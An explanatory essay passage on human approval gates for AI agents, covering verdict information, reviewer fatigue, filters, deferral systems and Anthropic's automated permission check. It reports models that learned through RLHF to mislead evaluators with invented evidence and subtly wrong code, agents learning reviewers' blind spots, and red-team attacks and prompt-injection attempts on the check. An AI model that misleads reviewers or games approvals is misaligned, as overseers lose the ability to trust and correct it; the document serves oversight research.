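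The feedback in these experiments came from test programs and language models, not busy human reviewers, and it was always relevant. Clinicians asked to explain their overrides, by contrast, often typed nonsense. The results therefore show what a model could learn from good comments, but reviewers at a gate may write few of them.

### The few-bits argument

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts, seems to convey information extremely slowly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) when it trains by predicting existing text. When it trains on pass-or-fail scores, it gets at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may be 10,000 or even a million tokens long.

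Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tests the same idea by training a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits. A small change to the model should be able to hold that little information. Training an add-on with about 3 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while the model's own 8 billion stayed frozen, worked as well as retraining the whole model.

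People usually reply that these few bits are the ones that matter. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with succeeding at a particular task, while a pass-or-fail score measures only that success. It points out that models often improve a lot within ten training steps, which would be hard to explain if only the number of bits mattered.

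In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained only 13 parameters of a model with more than 7 billion, a change that fits in 208 bits. Training with pass-or-fail scores raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 parameters on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. They suggest that a model imitating a solution has to store its incidental wording along with the useful parts. With scores, they suggest, the features that lead to success recur in high-scoring attempts, and the rest averages out.

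A change of 208 bits can't contain much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. The need for prior ability is also the main limit on what scores can teach. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) added random codes to the training data, which a model could learn only by memorising them. Training on the correct answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes. GRPO, which trains on scores, stored none of it, because the model almost never guessed a two-digit code and never guessed an eight-digit one, which left little or no success to learn from.

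A model trained with GRPO stored some information about the right answers when it could already produce them. On three-digit addition, it stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples, compared with 193 for a model trained on the answers, and both reached about 94% accuracy. An approval carries at most one bit, but it applies to the whole attempt, so a model can learn a long correct answer from one approval if it wrote that answer itself.

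At an approval gate, verdicts can teach an agent to run the tests before changing a database, because it will sometimes do so anyway. They are a very poor way to teach it that the backup server is called `kestrel-04`, because it is unlikely to guess the name. A reviewer can tell it the name in one typed correction.

### Collecting verdicts in bulk

Verdicts are also easy to collect, since users produce them in the course of their work. If each verdict carries 0.016 bits about danger, like those of the reviewer in the earlier examples, a million of them carry at most 16,000 bits. At 3 bits per token, about 270 comments of 20 tokens each would hold as much information, although only part of it would be about what the reviewer wanted. A company with millions of users could collect a million verdicts, while useful comments may be harder to get.

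Collecting many verdicts can make up for reviewers' inattention if their mistakes are random. Suppose reviewers deny 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of safe ones. One verdict gives very little information about an action, but over 100 verdicts a dangerous kind of action would get about 14 denials and a safe kind about 3, a difference that is usually large enough to tell them apart.

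More verdicts don't help when reviewers all make the same mistake. If they can't tell a malicious `setup.py` from a harmless one and approve both, the agent will learn that both are fine.

### Learning what gets approved

The reply that a score is all signal holds only if the score measures what the developer wants, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* acknowledges. A test suite for a programming puzzle may come close to measuring this. But a reviewer's approval measures whether the action looked acceptable, so an agent trained on approvals will learn to propose actions that look acceptable.

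Suppose an agent earns a reward when the reviewer approves its method and the method completes the task. A risky method works 95% of the time and a careful one 80%. If reviewers deny 60% of risky requests and 5% of careful ones, the risky method earns a reward 38% of the time and the careful one 76%, so training favours the careful method. If they instead deny 13.6% of risky requests, as the testers did, and 3% of careful ones, the risky method earns a reward 82% of the time and the careful one 78%, so training favours the risky method. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone.

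Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that training can also make mistakes harder to see. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

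After training, people approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs and 6.0 or 9.4 points more of the answers, depending on the reward. The share of correct work barely rose. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people rejected (a hit rate) fell from 59% to 35% with one reward and from 53% to 30% with the other. The model trained to answer questions invented or cherry-picked evidence. The model trained to write programs produced partly wrong code that was harder to read and passed all the tests people thought to try.

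Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The method did no better than chance on their models, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

Those models are now old, and each had only about 7 billion parameters. They also learned from imitations of human judgement rather than directly from human verdicts on an agent's actions. The 2026 experiments with text feedback didn't use human verdicts either. They scored the models with tests or with other models.

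*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) has since analyzed the problem mathematically. It considers an AI system that infers an objective from a message about what its designer wants, then pursues that fixed, outcome-based objective. The objective can't contain more information about the designer's wishes than the message does, so an objective learned from a thousand approve-or-deny verdicts contains at most a thousand bits of information about those wishes. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. A less capable system with the same objective can be safe and useful.

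The proof assumes a system that finds the best possible way to pursue its objective, which no current agent does. It also assumes that the objective is based on outcomes. An approve-or-deny reviewer judges a proposed action before it has an outcome. The theorem may therefore not cover an agent trained only on these verdicts, but the agent would still learn the reviewer's blind spots.

A developer who trains on approvals can check for this problem by having experts with plenty of time judge random samples of the actions approved before and after training. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the approval rate alone would have looked like progress.

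## Deciding which actions reach a person

A reviewer who answers 10,000 requests to find 100 dangerous actions spends almost all their effort on safe ones. An automatic filter could let ordinary requests through and send the reviewer only the suspicious ones. If it flags 90% of dangerous actions and 4% of safe ones, the reviewer sees 90 dangerous actions and 396 safe ones. The dangerous share of what they review rises from 1% to about 18.5%, and the most a verdict can convey rises from 0.081 to about 0.69 bits.

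Banks often screen for fraud this way because their analysts can't check everything. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used a million synthetic account applications modelled on real ones, 1.1% of them fraudulent. About 11% of the alerts were fraudulent when the filter was set to flag 5% of legitimate applications, and about 6% when it was set to flag 15%.

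### Who has the final say

A higher ceiling doesn't by itself make the agent safer. The reviewer in the earlier examples denies 60% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones. If they deny flagged actions at the same rates and have the final say, they stop 54 of the 100 dangerous actions, compared with 60 when they reviewed everything. They approve 36 of the 90 that the filter flagged, and the 10 that it missed run without review.

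The table compares this arrangement with two others. As before, a wrongly blocked action costs $20 and a review costs $1.

| Arrangement | Requests a person reads | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions blocked | Total cost at $10,000 per miss | Total cost at $100 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviews everything | 10,000 | 60 | 495 | $420,000 | $23,900 |
| Filter flags, person decides | 486 | 54 | 20 | $461,000 | $5,500 |
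| Filter's blocks stand | 0 | 90 | 396 | $108,000 | $8,900 |

When a miss is very costly, letting the filter's blocks stand is by far the cheapest arrangement. When a miss costs $100, giving the person the final say is cheaper, because they release nearly all the safe actions that the filter flagged. An operator can also let blocks stand but allow appeals. If the agent appealed a tenth of the blocks to this reviewer, the gate would still stop about 86 dangerous actions.

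If the person does have the final say, screening increases the number of dangerous actions stopped only if the person catches more than two-thirds of the dangerous ones they see. They could, because people lower their criterion when targets become more common. If this reviewer's criterion fell by 0.5, their hit rate would rise to 77%, and they would stop 70 dangerous actions and block 50 safe ones.

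But showing people fewer requests, with a higher share of dangerous ones, doesn't guarantee better review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. Overreaching actions rose from 39% of prompts to about 52%, yet people with rules denied a much smaller share of those actions than people without rules did. The rules themselves may have lowered the denial rate, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of screening.

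The argument for a filter is that reviewers have limited attention. If each missed dangerous action costs $10,000, a reviewer who never tired should also check the 9,514 unflagged actions. They would stop 6 more dangerous actions, preventing $60,000 of damage at a cost of about $19,000 in review time and false alarms.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who does tire. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have answered C requests. After that, each further request lowers their chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. If ℓ is the number of requests so far:

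reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and a filter sent actions that scored above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that ran, either because the filter did not send them to the reviewer or because the reviewer approved them.

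| Requests before tiring (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that ran at the best share | Dangerous actions that ran when everything was sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action was worse than sending about two-thirds of them, because the extra requests took attention away from the dangerous ones.

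Turan acknowledges that the fatigue is an assumption. No people took part, and nobody has fitted the formula to data from real reviewers. The formula also makes the generous assumption that a fresh reviewer never misses anything. Turan thought two-thirds of the actions should need approval or be blocked outright, a far higher share than a developer would normally see.

The result also requires a filter that ranks actions usefully. If the scores were random, every extra review would add at least a 20% chance of catching any danger it contained, and sending everything would be best. In the screening example, where the filter is informative, fatigue can make it better to send only the flagged actions. Suppose a reviewer with a C of 50 answers every request in one sitting. By Turan's formula, they would stop about 21 dangerous actions if they saw all 10,000 requests and about 28 if they saw only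 the 486 flagged ones. If they reviewed the 486 over ten sittings and recovered fully between sittings, they would catch all 90 dangerous actions among the flagged ones.

A filter also needs a standard for what counts as risky. Turan had three language models label the 125 actions, instructing them to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following person. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real developers might agree more or less than this, but if they differ as much, a filter tuned to one developer's tolerance for risk will send another too many requests or too few.

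### Learning when to ask

A fixed threshold sends the same requests to a tired reviewer as to a fresh one. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, trains a system to decide whether a model or a person should answer each case. The basic rule is to ask the person when they are more likely than the model to be right. Most such systems assume the person's accuracy never changes.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases it has already sent to the person. In the simulation that trains it, the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. The simulated person tires only from the cases they handle. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to send, within a limit on the person's time.

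The benefit depended on how quickly the simulated person tired. The table gives accuracy on a set of everyday images, averaged over different ways of dividing the work between the person and the model.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best competing system |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly tires | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires normally | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

The simulation treats every case as equally tiring and the person's mistakes as random. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) replayed the real answers of three image labellers whose accuracy had drifted. Their system improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over one that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be chance.

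Most of the gain came from learning when each person usually did well or badly. In simulations of the same three people, withholding all information about whether their recent answers were right reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. That is encouraging for approval gates, where such information is scarce. But Mou and colleagues warn that a system that rarely asks a person can't detect that they have recovered unless it sends an occasional request to check.

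With several reviewers, sending each case to the one most likely to be right would overload the best reviewer. Alves and colleagues' system, DeCCaF, estimates each reviewer's chance of a mistake on each case, then assigns a whole batch at once without exceeding any reviewer's workload limit. It can learn from past cases that only one reviewer decided. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%.

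All three systems learn from cases with known answers. A bank eventually finds out about much of its fraud, but an agent's operator may never learn that an approved command leaked a password. Planted test cases could supply some of the missing answers.

### When a second judgement adds information

A gate could also ask for two judgements of the same action. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each has a d′ of 1.9 and the gate averages their levels of suspicion. If the noise in their judgements has a correlation of ρ, then:

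combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Adding a second reviewer whose noise is independent of the first's raises d′ to 2.7 and raises the hit rate at a 5% false-alarm rate from 60% to 85%. If the two reviewers' noise has a correlation of 0.5, the hit rate rises only to 71%. If their noise is identical, the hit rate stays at 60%.

Reviewers also make the same mistakes when they lack the same evidence. Adding a second person who sees only `python3 setup.py` doesn't improve the review, but adding an automated check that reads the file can improve it a lot.

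People and AI systems share many errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers denied only 6 of the dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed, compared with the 16 or so we would expect if the two had erred independently. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people's forecasting errors also correlate with those of language models, and that changing the models' instructions didn't reliably fix this.

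Combining human judgement with a model's could still improve accuracy. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time. The correlation between people's errors and models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so a person was a more useful second opinion than another model.

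Nobody knows in advance which of the two answers to trust, though. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between them, based on stated confidence and similar clues. Even the best rule in each of 260 set-ups scored, on average, 0.3 points lower than always using whichever source was better overall.

Showing people the AI's work seemed to make their errors more alike. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, and those who saw several candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6%. For detailed plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on unsafe plans and rose on safe ones. That pattern fits a higher criterion, meaning that people needed stronger evidence before they judged a plan unsafe. The study compared conditions but did not establish that the assistance caused the difference.

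People who mistake shared evidence for independent confirmation can end up worse off than if they had worked alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the expected error of someone who does this:

expected error = 1/T + 2λτ/T²

Here τ is the precision of the AI's evidence, T is the combined precision of the AI's evidence, the person's evidence and what was known beforehand, and λ measures the overlap between the two judgements. If each of these three sources has a precision of 1, a person working alone has an expected error of 0.5. Adding the AI's judgement reduces this to 0.33 if there is no overlap, but the benefit disappears when λ reaches 0.75. Above 0.75, the AI's help makes the person less accurate.

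Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, keep the judgements separate. A person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks any tie. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting one person decide after seeing the AI's advice. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent, the method is right with probability:

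ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person must break the tie correctly.

The errors weren't independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person sided with the AI slightly more than half the time. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and the second person sided with it in 71% of the ties where it was right.

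If the filter and reviewers in the screening example made independent errors, the same procedure would stop about 79 of the 100 dangerous actions while blocking only about 62 safe ones. This would improve the verdicts but wouldn't save reviewers' attention, because a person would have to read all 10,000 requests and a second person nearly 900 of them.

### The dispute over automated checks

Anthropic has chosen to save users' attention by making its automated check the default in Claude Code, and in October 2026 it announced that it would do the same in most other Claude apps. When the check blocks an action, the block stands unless the user intervenes. The agent looks for another way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure,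 the systems a company's customers rely on.

The best argument for this arrangement is that the check caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, while people caught 13.6%. Fatigue doesn't affect the check, and it can gather evidence that a prompt leaves out. For example, before the agent publishes code, the check looks up whether the destination is public. It also interrupts less often. Gusto, a payroll company, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block.

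Outside tests give the check some further support. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On previously unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 720 times to hijack Claude models with instructions hidden in the material they read, and never succeeded while the check was on. This is limited evidence that the check works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models with the permission checks off. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average.

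Automated review also did less well in the simulated day of errands in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The group with automated review blocked about 54% of overreaching actions, calculated from the published differences, compared with 60% for people who approved each action themselves. Whether to phone an airport or buy a lounge pass depends on what the user wants, which a model may not know. This result doesn't contradict the 89% figure, because the two checks were different systems, but it suggests an automated check's advantage may be largest for plainly destructive commands.

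Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame poor review on the way companies build agents. They argue that reviewers have to follow a fast, dense stream of steps while doing their own work, and that relying on agents erodes the skills reviewers need to spot mistakes. They draw on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator has had when they must take over in a rare, difficult case. If companies train agents on the approvals of worn-out reviewers, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

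Mitchell and colleagues propose designing agents and workplaces around what reviewers need. Reviewers would record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. They would take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers would choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving an action, and would stop rewarding sheer output. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures have drawbacks. For instance, tracking how long people spend on reviews is also workplace surveillance.

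The strongest point in favour of their position is that reviewers' performance can improve. The richest display that Hossain and colleagues tested more than doubled the information in each verdict, though reviews took twice as long. Berger and colleagues' results support asking for a person's judgement before showing them the machine's. But nobody has tested the whole programme on people reviewing agents, and much of the evidence that AI use erodes skill comes from self-reports or other tasks, such as essay writing. A decline in performance during the session can't explain most of the failures in Anthropic's experiment, since testers also missed most of the dangerous commands that appeared early. Months of earlier reliance on agents might have made them worse at reviewing, but the company didn't report how much experience they had.

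Mitchell and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Anthropic but also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, to save people's attention for decisions that do. They expect people to lose the ability to make those decisions without continued practice, whereas Anthropic's advice works only if developers who rarely review anything still do it well when a live database is at stake. Anthropic's own experiment gives little reason to expect this, although developers may take more care with their own systems than testers did with a disposable one.

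An experiment could compare developers who had used auto mode for several months with developers who had approved actions by hand for the same period. Both groups would review the same high-stakes requests, some dangerous and some that only looked dangerous. If the auto-mode group had the higher d′, avoiding routine prompts would have helped them more than the lost practice hurt them.
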